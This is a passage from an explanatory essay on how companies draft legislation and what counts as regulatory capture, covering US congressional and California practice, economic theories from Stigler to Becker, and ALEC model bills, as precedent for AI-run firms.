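# Industry authorship of legislation and regulatory capture as precedent for AI

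## How can a company's own text become law, and when is that capture?

Industry authorship means that a company or its representatives draft text that a lawmaker introduces or a legislature enacts. Regulatory capture means that a regulated industry steers law or regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. A company's authorship of a bill doesn't prove capture, though people often treat it as proof. Companies write some good laws, and an industry can steer a rule in its own favor without writing any of it.

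Most of the evidence on both subjects comes from the United States, where the legislative system is unusually open to outside text. Every member of Congress can originate legislation. In most other democracies a prime minister or another executive official does so, and ordinary legislators generally cannot, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Introducing a House Bill or Resolution* (2023). An American company therefore needs one willing legislator to introduce its draft, while a company elsewhere might need a ministry.

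### From a lawyer's draft to a statute

Anyone, including a company's lawyer, may draft a federal bill, but only a member of Congress can introduce it. The First Amendment protects the right to petition, and a member may introduce a proposal as received or redraft it, as the Library of Congress explained on THOMAS, its former legislative website. House rules allow, but don't require, the member to add "by request" after the sponsor's name to show that the bill was someone else's idea.

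Before it is introduced, the draft will almost certainly go through the House's Office of the Legislative Counsel, whose attorneys put policy into legal form. No rule requires this, but the Congressional Research Service describes use of the office as nearly universal. The office keeps its communications confidential, so a company's text can reach the House floor in a professional drafter's wording with no public record of its origin.

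The Speaker then refers the bill to a committee. From that moment the text belongs to the House, and even the sponsor can correct a typing error only by amendment, in committee or on the floor. A lobbyist who did not work on the original draft can still give a committee member a marked-up copy with replacement language, which the member can offer as an amendment. The archived House guide *The Legislative Process* describes how a committee that has changed a bill heavily may report a "clean bill" with a new number that includes all the amendments. Anyone who wants to know who wrote a particular sentence has to trace it back through the versions.

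The House passes the bill by simple majority, and the Senate then takes it through committee, debate and a vote again. If the two chambers pass different versions, a conference committee can work out a common one, according to the U.S. House of Representatives' *The Legislative Process*. Both chambers must approve identical text before the president can sign it.

A lot of legislative text skips most of the formal stages. A rider is a provision, often on an unrelated subject, that legislators attach to a larger bill that must pass. Members who would have voted against the provision on its own may accept it rather than defeat a bill that keeps the government open. Negotiators also settle a good deal of text before the formal stages begin. Sitaraman (2015), a law professor and former Senate aide, gives an example in *The Origins of Legislation*, a study of how Congress drafts bills. Staff from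 the two chambers negotiated the text of the Drug Quality and Security Act of 2013 before either chamber had passed anything. An outside party who waits for the public debate may be too late to influence the drafting.

After the president signs a statute, an agency commonly fills in details such as temperatures, amounts and deadlines through a process called notice and comment. The agency publishes a proposed rule, takes comments from the public and must consider them before it issues the final version. A company can propose replacement wording in its comment. Final rules appear in the Federal Register and then in the Code of Federal Regulations. The archived civics guide *How Laws Are Made* explains that Congress can respond to a rule it dislikes by withdrawing the agency's authority, and that courts can strike down a rule that exceeds that authority.

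Sometimes an agency and an industry write a statute together and send it to Congress. Under a 1992 law, drug manufacturers pay fees that help fund the Food and Drug Administration's review of their applications, and the agency commits to performance goals in return. In Sitaraman's account of the law's 2012 renewal, the agency met repeatedly with industry and other interested parties to agree on legislative language, fee levels and goals, and posted the draft agreement online in September 2011. The Secretary of Health and Human Services sent the language to Congress the following January, and the committees marked it up and passed it.

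### Who else writes bills

None of this is illegal or rare. In a survey of congressional staff that Sitaraman cites, respondents attributed 34% of first drafts to outside groups and policy experts, and 25% to the White House and agencies. These figures are staff impressions, and the 34% includes charities and professors as well as companies. Sitaraman's examples of private authors include Jeannie Suk, a Harvard law professor who reportedly helped write a design protection bill that grew out of her own article, and the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars.

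Outside groups' role in legislation is easier to see in California, because committee staff there may name a bill's outside "sponsor" in their published analysis. Lobbyists in the state can write an entire bill and have a legislator introduce it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California lawmakers and lobbyists hustle to write hundreds of bills* (2019). In *Groups as Lawmakers*, Kroeger (2022) found, using analyses from 1993 to 2014, that 40% of the bills introduced and more than 60% of those that became law had an outside sponsor.

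Many of those sponsors were not companies. Staff most often named labour unions and liberal public interest groups, including advocates for the poor, civil liberties and gay rights, according to a newspaper analysis carried in Lake Tahoe News' *Interest groups often write legislation*. Trade associations, local governments and state agencies also appeared frequently. CalMatters' *Battles over business regulation resume in California’s Capitol with new legislation* (2026) reports that every year unions, plaintiffs' attorneys, consumer organisations and environmental advocates persuade friendly legislators to introduce bills that would tighten regulation of business or make companies easier to sue.

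Outside groups also write model bills, which are templates for lawmakers in several states to copy and adapt. These appeal to part-time legislators with few staff because they provide a ready-made bill to sponsor. Copying alone is weak evidence of capture. Seat belt laws, for example, are nearly identical in many states, as the National Press Foundation's *How to Report on “Copycat Legislation,” from Abortion to Critical Race Theory* (2022) notes, and nobody considers them a scandal.

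How much the public learns about who wrote a bill depends heavily on the legislator. In 2015 KQED's *For California's Powerful, Following the Law Often Means Writing It Yourself* compared two bills. Assemblyman Ken Cooley cheerfully said that he had not written his own bill, which would loosen limits on how many carbon allowances a company could hold. The listed sponsor was a manufacturers' association, which had asked technical and legal experts for the language. Senator Jerry Hill's bill on property taxes for commercial aircraft followed a private meeting, and two people who attended said the airlines had draft language ready. Hill's bill named no sponsor. He reserved that word for bills that lobbyists control throughout, including the amendments, and said he made the decisions on his own bill.

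No rule required either man to disclose anything. KQED found sponsors listed on 15% of bills in 2013–14, compared with the 39% that the San Jose Mercury News had counted for 2007–08. One legislator's chief of staff said the Capitol had stopped identifying so many because of the Mercury News's coverage. Counts of named sponsors are therefore probably too low, especially for the years after reporters began looking. Two 2026 bills would have required the legislature to post lobbyists' position letters, as at least ten other state legislatures do. CalMatters (2026) reported that neither got a hearing in the Assembly and that the chair of the responsible committee thought better access did not need a law.

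### When influence becomes capture

Writing the text of a law is one way a company can influence it. In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, a 2024 study of lobbying by AI companies, Wei, Ezell and colleagues count industry influence as capture only when the outcome goes against the public interest. They point out that some industry participation is both inevitable and desirable, since regulators need technical knowledge that companies have.

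Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, set a more demanding test, and it is the one to hold the later cases against. They define capture as a process or result in which regulation is "consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest" and towards the industry's interests, by the industry's own intent and action. Someone who alleges capture has three things to show:

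1. **A defeasible account of the public interest.** "Defeasible" means open to defeat by evidence or argument. "Rules should serve the people" fails, because nothing could count against it. "This rule should prevent fires at a cost that buyers would accept" passes, because a critic can dispute the goal or check the numbers.
2. **A shift in policy** away from the public interest, on that account of it, and towards the industry.
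3. **Action and intent by the industry** behind the shift, effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

The public interest is the hardest of these to define. Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, suggests taking the definition from the statutes Congress has passed, so that capture of an agency means a departure from the statute's purpose. That works for agencies but helps much less when an industry is suspected of writing the statute. In a new field, there may also be no agreed account of the public interest. When Wei and colleagues asked AI policy experts in 17 interviews what the regulation of general-purpose AI should achieve, the experts named 14 distinct goals.

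The requirement of action and intent rules out much of the evidence commonly cited for capture. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate attorney, wrote to a railroad president advising him not to seek repeal of the law behind the new Interstate Commerce Commission, because the railroads could make the commission useful to themselves. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as evidence that the commission was captured. Carpenter and Moss observe that it shows only what one interested lawyer predicted. Nor is a decision that benefits the industry enough to prove capture. In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission refused to widen the broadcast spectrum, which spared existing stations new competition, and later writers attributed the decision to those stations' quiet influence. Moss and Carpenter's *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention* summarises a re-examination of the case that found no evidence of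 improper pressure from the broadcasters. Listeners and radio manufacturers had wanted the same decision.

Carpenter and Moss accept that a standard this high will miss some real capture. It may miss more than they acknowledge, since the meetings where an industry shows its intent are mostly private, as Hill's was. But accusations of capture are a poor substitute for evidence. In *Regulatory Capture's Self‐Serving Application*, Yackee (2022) studied 41 regulations and guidance documents from the Food and Drug Administration and found that parties who had failed to get what they wanted were more likely to call the process captured.

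### Strong, weak and corrosive capture

Capture comes in degrees. It is weak when industry influence makes a regulation worse than it should be but the public is still better off with the regulation than without it. It is strong when the public would do better to scrap the regulation or replace it entirely. Moss and Carpenter put this in a simple inequality. Let *B* be a regulation's benefits, *K* its costs, *C* the loss that capture causes, and *η* the net benefit a policy must reach to be worth having. A regulation that would otherwise be worthwhile suffers strong capture when

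*B* − *K* − *C* < *η*.

Suppose a programme has benefits of 100 and costs of 60, and the threshold for net benefits is zero. Capture is weak if it causes a loss of 30, because net benefits are still 10, and strong if it causes a loss of 50, because net benefits fall to -10. The same loss can therefore be tolerable in a very valuable programme but push a marginal one below the threshold.

The economists who developed the theory of capture in the twentieth century were mostly thinking of established firms that use regulation to keep out competitors. Carpenter and Moss add corrosive capture, in which firms get regulation weakened or removed. One deregulatory tool they discuss is pre-emption, in which the law of a higher level of government displaces state or local law. For example, in the 1990s and early 2000s two federal banking regulators issued rulings that freed the institutions they supervised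 from state mortgage laws.

The right remedy depends on the direction of the capture. Deregulation may cure capture that shuts out rivals, but when capture is corrosive, deregulation is what the industry wanted. Moss and Carpenter think corrosive capture is now probably the more common kind. Because credible evidence of strong capture of either kind is hard to find, they suspect it is rare. The evidence may be scarce partly because their test is hard to meet.

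### A bill with industry text and a rule without it

A company can write an entire bill without the result being capture. In a hypothetical case, a maker of home batteries drafts a bill that requires every battery sold in the state to switch itself off at 60 degrees, and a legislator introduces it unchanged. The state fire marshal checks the figure against fire records and concludes that it is the right temperature. Rival makers can meet the requirement cheaply. If the public interest here is fewer fires at modest cost, the bill serves it. The company may well profit, but there is no capture because policy has not moved away from the public interest.

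Now suppose that the legislature's staff write the bill, and that it requires an agency to choose a safe temperature. The agency's engineers favour 60 degrees. The company has test results showing that its batteries catch fire at 70. It withholds them, warns the agency that any limit below 80 would cause shortages, and hires away the engineer who doubts this. The agency's lawyers write a rule that sets the limit at 80, and the company secures the same result at two later reviews. A search for copied wording would find nothing, yet the company has knowingly made the limit less safe. This is corrosive capture, and weak capture if the 80-degree rule still does more good than harm. If the company's original bill had instead required a sensor on which it held the only patent, writing the bill could have helped it keep out rivals.

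An AI-run firm would be a company in which AI systems make the main decisions, including those about lobbying, with little or no human direction. It would have the same routes for influencing the law as the battery maker, and much the same reasons to use them. Past cases of capture are a precedent for such a firm only in that they show how companies have used those routes and how much of the work needed people.

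## Why would regulation end up serving the firms it regulates?

Legislatures often side with companies over consumers, even though consumers outnumber companies and have the votes legislators need to stay in office. Economists and political scientists have several explanations. Some describe a bargain between an industry and politicians, while others describe how even an honest official can end up favouring the industry without one.

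Political scientists were already writing in the 1950s that industries had captured the agencies meant to regulate them, as Altshuler recounts, and the Chicago economist George Stigler supplied an economic explanation about two decades later. His explanation grew out of a 1962 study of electricity rates with Claire Friedland, which Chicago Booth Review (1993) ranks as one of his two main contributions on regulation. They found no evidence that regulation had lowered prices for consumers, according to ProMarket (2022). This raised the possibility that regulation was benefiting someone else.

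### Five firms against ten million consumers

Olson (1965) showed in *The Logic of Collective Action* that a group with a shared interest won't necessarily act on it, even if every member is rational and self-interested. People had generally assumed that a group would act on its interest as a single person would. Much of the later work rests on Olson's argument.

Suppose a rule would move $100 million from 10 million consumers to five firms, so that each consumer loses $10 and each firm gains $20 million. If a campaign for or against the rule costs $5 million, one firm could pay for the whole campaign and still come out $15 million ahead if the rule passed. The consumers could match that spending for 50 cents each, but one consumer's 50 cents has no noticeable effect on the outcome, and she keeps her $10 if the rule fails whether or not she contributed. Each consumer therefore does best to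 keep her money and hope that the others pay, and $10 is hardly worth the time it would take her to find out that the rule exists.

Olson called a group "privileged" if at least one member gains enough to pay for the common benefit alone, as each firm does here. If the campaign cost $30 million, no firm would pay for it alone, but the five could pay $6 million each and still gain $14 million apiece. Olson called this an "intermediate" group. Its members would notice if one refused to pay, and they may or may not reach an agreement. The consumers are a "latent" group, so large that nobody notices whether any one member helps.

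As a group grows, each member's share of the benefit shrinks, and it becomes less likely that any small subset will gain enough to bear the cost. Organising also becomes harder, because there are more people to find, persuade and bargain with.

Large groups do organise when they can use what Olson called selective incentives, rewards or penalties that apply only to individual members. Unions can require membership, and the American Medical Association publishes scientific journals for doctors. The American Farm Bureau Federation owes its start to government, because many states would not fund an agricultural adviser for a county until its farmers had formed an association.

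Olson thought this explained why business had so many lobbies. Of 1,247 organisations in a congressional index of lobbying for 1946–49, 825 represented business. Most trade associations were small. In the metal products industry, 153 of 421 had fewer than 20 members. These numbers show who had organised, but not whose lobbying succeeded.

In Olson's view, business as a whole is itself a latent group, and its general lobbies were no stronger than those of labour or the farmers. It had failed to stop progressive taxation and social-welfare laws. By his argument, we should expect an industry to win a tariff or a tax loophole that few outsiders are watching, but to do much less well on questions that divide the country.

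Olson's theory explains some of the groups that sponsor bills in California less well. Unions fit it easily, but civil liberties and consumer organisations attract supporters who could enjoy any victory without contributing. Olson acknowledged that altruistic people might act for a group, but thought this usually had no practical importance. That seems too strong, because Congress passed major car safety and environmental laws in the 1960s and 1970s over the objections of concentrated industries, and those laws benefited the kind of large, scattered public that Olson expected to lose.

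### Regulation as something industries buy

Stigler (1971), in *The theory of economic regulation*, treated regulation as a good that industries demand and politicians supply. His central claim was that, as a rule, an industry acquires its regulation, which is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". He allowed for exceptions, such as the heavy taxes on whiskey and playing cards. People now associate the phrase "regulatory capture" with Stigler more than with anyone else, but he never used it in the article, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*.

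What the state has to sell is its power to coerce. Stigler listed four things an industry might want from it:

- Money. Domestic airlines had received $1.5 billion in "air mail" subsidies through 1968, whether or not they carried mail.
- Control over the entry of rivals. The number of federally licensed trucking carriers fell from 20,788 in 1945 to 15,923 in 1959, while freight grew enormously.
- Policies that affect substitutes and complements. Butter producers want the state to suppress margarine, and airlines want it to subsidise airports.
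- Price-fixing. Banks benefited from a federal ban on paying interest on demand deposits.

Stigler thought most industries would prefer control over entry even to cash. His example was the quota on imported oil, which made petroleum products cost the public about $5 billion more a year. A subsidy of $2.5 billion in cash would have satisfied the industry equally well and cost the public half as much, but it would have attracted new refiners, and existing refiners would have had to share the money with them. Stigler hypothesized that every industry with enough political power will try to control entry.

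Elections give politicians a reason to grant these favours. A traveller chooses between the train and the plane every time she buys a ticket, but she votes only every few years, for one representative who decides hundreds of questions. She has little reason to study any one of them. A representative who turns down ten large industries, however, can expect all ten to support a more obliging successor. In return for favours, an industry provides votes and resources, including campaign contributions, fund-raising and jobs for party workers.

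The industry does not get everything it would choose. Small firms have votes too, so the oil quotas equaled 11.4% of daily input for the smallest refiners and only 3.8% for the largest. Hearings and delays cost money. Outsiders can also influence decisions, as when a town stops a railroad from closing an unprofitable line.

Stigler tested the theory on the weight limits that states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Trucks were taking short-haul freight from the railroads but competed poorly over long distances. He therefore expected the railroads to fight hardest for low limits where their average haul was short. He also expected higher limits where farmers owned many trucks and where the roads were good. The data fitted these predictions. For four-wheel trucks, the limit was about 2,900 pounds higher for each additional 100 miles of average rail haul, and the three factors together accounted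 for half of the variation among the 48 states. For six-wheel trucks, they accounted for only a quarter. Stigler described all three factors as statistically significant, but road quality had a t-value of 1.15 for six-wheel trucks, well below the usual threshold of about 2.

The trucking test is also less decisive than it looks, because a state that cared only about its highways would set lower weight limits where the roads were poor. The rules in Texas and Louisiana are more persuasive than the regression. Both states limited trucks to a 7,000-pound load if they served two or more railroad stations, and so competed with the railroad, but allowed 14,000 pounds if they served only one. Concern for the roads doesn't explain that difference, since a heavy truck does the same damage in both cases.

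His second test, on occupational licensing, went worse. For 11 occupations, Stigler asked whether states licensed an occupation earlier if it was larger or more concentrated in cities, since both should make it politically stronger. Nine of the 22 coefficients were statistically significant and had the sign he expected. The rest were not significant, many had the wrong sign, and he conceded that the results were "not robust". He also found that professionals in licensed occupations earned an average of $8,741 in 1960, compared with $5,768 in unlicensed ones. He took this as a sign that richer occupations could win licensing, but he had to assume that they were richer before they got it. Licensing restricts competition, so it could have caused some of the gap.

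In *Theories of Economic Regulation*, Posner (1974) considered the economists' version of capture the most promising theory available, but found significant weaknesses in both the theory and the research meant to support it.

### Why the price stops short of monopoly

If an industry could simply buy the regulation it wanted, regulated prices would be monopoly prices. They usually aren't. Sam Peltzman, Stigler's colleague at Chicago, explained why in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* (1976). Peltzman's politician wants to maximise political support, *M*, which depends on the price consumers pay, *p*, and the profit the industry earns, *π*:

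*M* = *M*(*p*, *π*), where *π* depends on *p*.

Support falls as the price rises and grows as profit rises. The politician raises the price until the support lost from angry consumers just equals the support gained from grateful producers:

−∂*M*/∂*p* = (∂*M*/∂*π*) × (d*π*/d*p*).

The left side is positive because a higher price always annoys consumers. The right side must therefore be positive too, which means profit is still rising with price at the point the politician chooses. Profit stops rising at the monopoly price, so the politician must choose a lower price. The chosen price will be above the competitive one as long as the first increase in profit wins more support than the higher price loses.

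Take an industry with costs of $20 a unit that sells 100 − *p* units at price *p*. Its profit, *π*, is (*p* − 20)(100 − *p*), which is zero at the competitive price of $20 and peaks at $1,600 at the monopoly price of $60. Let each dollar of profit add one unit of political support and each dollar on the price remove 40, so that total support is *M* = *π* − 40*p*. The politician gets the most support by setting the price at $40. Raising it from $59 to $60 would add $1 to profit but still lose 40 units of support. If consumers ignored the price, the politician would set it at $60. If they were twice as attentive, it would stay at $20.

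In Peltzman's theory, producers in a competitive industry such as trucking have a lot to gain from regulation, and so do the customers of a natural monopoly such as an electric utility. Both sides have less reason to seek regulation when the industry's price is already near the political compromise between them. Politicians in the theory also do favours for consumers, so a regulation that helps consumers does not refute it. That makes the theory more realistic but also harder to test, unless someone independently measures how much weight politicians give each group.

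*A Theory of Competition Among Pressure Groups for Political Influence* (Becker, 1983) shifted attention from the politician to the pressure groups. Groups that receive subsidies and groups that pay for them both exert pressure, and the outcome depends partly on how efficiently each does so. It also depends on deadweight loss, the value a policy destroys in transferring wealth from one group to another. If consumers lose $150 million so that firms can gain $100 million, the deadweight loss is $50 million.

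Becker's main result is that as deadweight loss rises, subsidised firms get less for each dollar they take and have less reason to lobby, while the people who pay lose more and have more reason to resist. Wasteful favours should therefore be harder to keep than efficient ones. Becker could explain in the same way why governments sometimes correct market failures, because a policy that creates more value than it costs gives its supporters more to fight for. But payers can only exert this pressure if they can organise, and the consumers in Olson's example may never notice that their loss has grown from $10 to $15.

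### What the contest costs

Deadweight loss leaves out the resources people spend fighting over a policy, as Tullock pointed out in *The Welfare Costs of Tariffs, Monopolies, and Theft* (1967). Anne Krueger named this activity rent-seeking in *The Political Economy of the Rent-Seeking Society* (1974). A rent here is income above what someone would earn in a competitive market, and rent-seeking is using resources to win such income through politics.

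Suppose five firms compete for one exclusive licence worth $100 million, and each has a one-in-five chance of winning it. Each would be willing to spend up to $20 million, so together they might spend the entire $100 million on lawyers and lobbyists who could otherwise have done useful work. Counting only the transfer from consumers to the winner would leave out the loss of that work.

Krueger estimated that rents in Turkey, largely from import licences, came to about 15% of the country's gross national product. As Henderson notes in an encyclopedia entry on rent-seeking, Krueger did not estimate how much of that value people used up in trying to win those rents. Tullock later concluded, tentatively, that democracies don't spend very much on rent-seeking. This is hard to explain if regulation is a purchase, because rivals should bid up the price of a favour that is worth $100 million and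 costs $1 million in lobbying. Perhaps politicians are constrained in what they can sell, or perhaps much of what lobbyists do isn't buying.

### Influence without a bargain

Lobbyists spend much of their time with legislators who already agree with them. If they were trying to buy votes, they should concentrate on the undecided. *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff, 2006) offers an explanation. In its model, lobbyists subsidise friendly legislators by giving them free labour, drafting and information. This help doesn't change the legislators' opinions, but it lets them do more to act on those opinions.

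A legislator might sincerely support both a battery bill and a school meals bill. Each needs 30 hours of staff time, but her staff have only 40, so without help they can finish only one. If a battery company's lobbyist does 20 hours of work on the battery bill, her staff can finish both. No one has bribed or persuaded her, and her constituents may be better off. Across a whole legislature, though, bills whose supporters can supply labour will tend to advance ahead of bills like the school meals one. The effect should be largest where legislators have the fewest staff.

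Sponsored bills in California pass at a high rate, which is consistent with this account, although sponsors may also choose bills that were likely to pass anyway. A legislative subsidy is not capture in itself, and charities can provide one too.

Wendy Wagner described a similar problem in agencies in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (2010). She defined information capture as control over a regulatory decision that a party gains through the volume and complexity of the information it submits. US administrative law encourages this. A court may strike down a rule if the agency ignored significant comments on it, and a company that fails to raise an objection in its comments may lose the chance to raise it in court. Companies therefore have good reason to send in everything rather than keep their comments brief.

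If the companies submit 10,000 pages and each takes two minutes to read, one careful reading takes agency staff about 333 hours, or more than eight working weeks for one person. A consumer group with one analyst may give up, leaving the agency with detailed criticism from only one side. Agency staff might also concede points just to finish the rule. This could happen even if every page were accurate and the staff were entirely loyal to the public. An observer would struggle to distinguish it from a case in which the industry was right and had the data to prove it, so the size of a submission doesn't establish capture.

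An industry can also benefit from allies who want the same rule for better reasons. Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked in federal regulation, called this pairing "bootleggers and Baptists" in a 1983 article of that name. Baptists supported laws against Sunday alcohol sales because they objected to drinking, and bootleggers benefited because the laws closed their legal competitors for a day each week. The two groups did not have to work together, since a politician could accept the bootleggers' support and give the Baptists' reasons in public.

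Bruce Ackerman and William Hassler described a modern example in *Clean Coal/Dirty Air* (1981). Environmentalists and producers of high-sulphur coal in the eastern United States both supported rules that pushed new power plants to install scrubbers, devices that remove sulphur from smoke. Power companies could have cut much of the pollution more cheaply by switching to low-sulphur western coal, but then the eastern producers would have lost business. Clean air was a good reason to regulate, but the industry influenced the method, which fewer people were watching. Yandle's account helps to explain how a favour to industry can survive public attention, but an industry's gain from a rule does not show that the Baptists, who support the rule on moral grounds, are wrong.

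### Airlines and trucking

Airlines and trucking were two of the best examples in Stigler's 1971 article. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled air routes and fares, had not allowed a new major airline since its creation in 1938. The Interstate Commerce Commission was receiving more than 5,000 applications a year for new trucking certificates. Both industries seemed to have the protection from new competitors that Stigler thought every industry wanted.

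Congress then passed the Airline Deregulation Act in 1978 and the Motor Carrier Act in 1980, which let in new competitors and loosened control over prices. Most of the large airlines had opposed the airline bill at first, and trucking companies and the drivers' union fought deregulation of their industry. Although these groups were small, well organised and had a great deal at stake, they lost to consumers, who were barely organised.

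Peltzman returned to the theory in *The Economic Theory of Regulation after a Decade of Deregulation* (1989) and defended it partly by arguing that regulation can use up the profits it creates. Airlines that could not compete on fares competed with more frequent flights and better meals, which raised their costs until little profit remained. By the late 1970s the airlines had less to defend and the waste had given other groups more reason to object, as Becker's model would predict.

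The defence works less well for trucking. Before the 1980 law, operating certificates were still valuable enough for trucking companies to buy them from one another and list them as assets. After the law passed, the US accounting standards board told the companies to write them off. The profits from regulation had evidently not disappeared before Congress acted. The theory's supporters had not predicted deregulation either. If a theory can explain both the protection of an industry and the removal of that protection, but only afterwards, neither event tests the theory much.

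Ideas seem to have mattered as well. Noll, in *The Economics and Politics of the Slowdown in Regulatory Reform*, writes that the policy changes of the late 1970s rested largely on economic research. Alfred Kahn, an economist, chaired the Civil Aeronautics Board from 1977 to 1978 and began loosening its rules before Congress had finished legislating. In *The Theory and Application of Regulation*, Kahn (1986) recalled that he had planned to go slowly, partly because the airlines had spent forty years in a "protectionist hothouse" and needed time to adjust. Within months he found that partial deregulation caused more problems than it solved, a conclusion that is hard to attribute to interest-group pressure.

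The two cases show that incumbents do not always win. They are weaker evidence against a tendency for incumbents to win, since the same industries had kept their protection for about four decades. Both cases also concern rules that kept out competitors. Stigler's four benefits explain little about corrosive capture, but Olson's argument applies to it equally well. When a safety rule is removed, a few firms save a lot of money, while the public bears a risk spread thinly over millions of people.

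### The trouble with asking who benefits

Daniel Carpenter's more basic objection to this literature is that scholars often infer capture when an industry benefits from regulation, as they did with the Federal Radio Commission. But regulation can benefit an industry for other reasons. Food safety rules, for instance, may increase sales by making people trust the food.

Carpenter formalised the argument in *Protection without Capture* (2004), which models an agency that approves new products, as the Food and Drug Administration does with drugs. The agency is uncertain about each product and learns more by waiting. It worries about approving something dangerous, but patients press it to act. The first drug for a disease meets a more urgent need than the fifth, so the agency can take longer over the fifth. Established companies may also get faster approvals because the agency knows them better.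 Judged only by its approval times, the agency would appear to be protecting incumbents from newcomers, even though no company had influenced it.

The same caution applies to newer arguments. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) draws on Stigler and Olson to argue that laws written for particular technologies, including AI, tend to favour the largest companies. The incentives it describes are real, but if a large company can afford compliance more easily than a small one, that doesn't show that it got the law passed. A legislature might also reasonably accept some loss of competition in return for safety.

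Defenders of the economic theory can reasonably reply that Stigler was not accusing anyone of misconduct. He thought criticising the Interstate Commerce Commission for favouring railroads made as much sense as criticising a grocery chain for selling groceries. His theory concerns patterns across many industries, which researchers can test without knowing anyone's motives.

This reply succeeds only when a public-interest account would not predict the same pattern. Such an account would also predict low weight limits on poor roads. A limit that halves when a truck begins to compete with a railroad is much harder to explain that way. An industry draft containing the same unusual exemption that later appears in the statute would be even stronger evidence.

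## How often do state legislatures pass bills written by outside groups?

US state legislatures are a good place to look for industry wording in statutes, because a group that wants the same law in many states usually writes one model bill and offers it to all of them. For *You elected them to write new laws* (2019), reporters from USA Today, the Arizona Republic and the Center for Public Integrity, a nonprofit newsroom, compared nearly a million bills with known model bills. About one bill in a hundred was a close copy, and more than 2,100 of the copies became law. The reporters classified about half of those laws as copies of models from industry groups.

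### How ALEC turns a draft into a model bill

The best-known source of model bills is the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a nonprofit that conservative activists founded in 1973. In *Who Passes Business's "Model Bills"?*, the political scientist Alexander Hertel-Fernandez (2014) put its membership at several hundred companies and about 2,000 state legislators, mostly Republicans. Those legislators made up roughly a third of all state legislators in the country.

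By 2019 a legislator paid $100 for two years of ALEC membership. A company paid at least $12,000 a year, plus $5,000 to join one of the task forces that draft the model bills, the Center for Public Integrity reported. Each task force covers a subject such as energy or taxes. It usually has one chair from a legislature and one from industry, and a company's vote counts the same as a legislator's. The task force debates a proposal in a closed session and votes on it, and then the proposal goes to ALEC's board, which consists entirely of legislators. If the board approves it, ALEC circulates the text and member legislators introduce it in their own states.

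ALEC's spokesman, Bill Meierling, said that only legislators can propose a model bill and that the board has the final say. But, as in Congress, a company needs only one willing legislator to propose its draft. ALEC's policy director once said that companies, attorneys and other outside sources write most of the bills. Hertel-Fernandez also cites a New York Times report, based on task force minutes, that corporate members sometimes killed drafts that most of the legislators wanted.

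ALEC's task forces also let a few companies with the same large stake write a bill for themselves, much as Olson's theory of small groups would predict. This avoids a problem that weakens general business associations, which have to please every member and so tend to take positions that offend nobody. Private prison companies sat on the criminal justice task force while it promoted mandatory minimum sentences. The National Restaurant Association worked with ALEC to distribute a bill that pre-empted local rules on paid sick leave.

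ALEC gives legislators a good deal of free help along with the text of bills. In the early 1990s it answered 100 to 200 of their research requests a month, often within hours. It also supplies expert witnesses for hearings and runs orientation sessions for new legislators, and corporate donations help pay for legislators' travel. Tommy Thompson, a former governor of Wisconsin, recalled that as a legislator he would take ALEC's ideas home, "disguise them a little bit" and declare them his own.

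Hertel-Fernandez told the Center for Public Integrity that ALEC's relationships with legislators matter as well as its bills, because ALEC approaches legislators early in their careers and sees them again every year. His 2019 book *State Capture* describes ALEC as part of a larger network with the think tanks of the State Policy Network and the activists of Americans for Prosperity. On that view, a rival group could not match ALEC just by posting model bills online.

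### Ten thousand copies

The 2019 investigation covered bills from 2010 to October 2018. The reporters found at least 10,000 that legislators had copied almost entirely from model bills, and 21% of these passed. Nearly 2,900 of the copies came from ALEC's model bills, and more than 600 of those became law.

Harvard Political Review's *Ghostwriting the Government* gives the investigation's breakdown of the bills that legislators introduced, and Vakil (2019), in *Industry and conservative special interest groups run wild in Virginia*, gives the one for those that became law:

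| Type of group behind the model | Copies introduced | Copies that became law | Share that became law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | about 4,000 | 1,151 | about 29% |
| Conservative | about 4,000 | 811 | about 20% |
| Liberal | about 1,600 | 142 | about 9% |

Bills copied from industry became law about three times as often as bills copied from liberal groups. Part of the gap is probably because Republicans controlled most state legislatures for most of the period.

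The industry total is uncertain. The reporters gave each bill a single label based on its dominant characteristic, although some conservative groups also promote bills that help industry. The three types account for all 2,104 laws, yet the Center for Public Integrity credits 950 laws to models from the Council of State Governments, a nonpartisan body that gives states research and policy guidance. Either the reporters filed many of the council's bills under one of the three labels, or its 950 laws overlap with those of other groups. If many of the council's laws are in the industry row, companies wrote fewer of these laws than the table suggests.

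A count also gives every law the same weight. The most widely adopted model in the investigation was "Right to Try", which lets terminally ill patients take drugs that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has not fully approved. The Goldwater Institute, a conservative think tank in Arizona, promoted it after Cancer Treatment Centers of America, a for-profit hospital chain, approached the institute. It passed in 41 states and then in Congress. The FDA was already approving more than 90% of such requests under an older programme, and a medical ethicist told the Center for Public Integrity that she had heard of two patients who had used the new law. A Wisconsin law that caps what injured nursing home residents can recover in damages also counts as one law.

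### What a text match measures

These counts depend on text reuse, the measured overlap of wording between two documents. According to the Center for Public Integrity, the reporters' software compared a model bill with a state bill only if they shared a keyword, such as "guns" or "abortion", to save computing time. It reduced words to their roots, so that "walked" and "walking" both became "walk", and looked for a shared string of at least six words. If it found one, it scored the pair out of 100, based on the longest shared string and the number of shared strings of at least five and at least ten words. The reporters counted only bills that scored 80 or more, but estimated that another 10,000 with lower scores were probably copies too.

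That formula does not penalise a bill for containing a lot of other text. Urban Milwaukee's *Outside Groups Co-Wrote 47 State Laws* reports that when the Wisconsin Democracy Campaign reviewed the state's share of the laws, it found that some were omnibus budgets containing parts of model bills. Such budgets can hardly be "almost entirely copied" from a model bill.

Political scientists often use a simpler measure called cosine similarity. It counts how often each word appears in two texts and ignores the order. If *A*ᵢ and *B*ᵢ are the counts of word *i* in the two texts, the score is

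cos(*A*, *B*) = Σ*A*ᵢ*B*ᵢ / (√Σ*A*ᵢ² × √Σ*B*ᵢ²).

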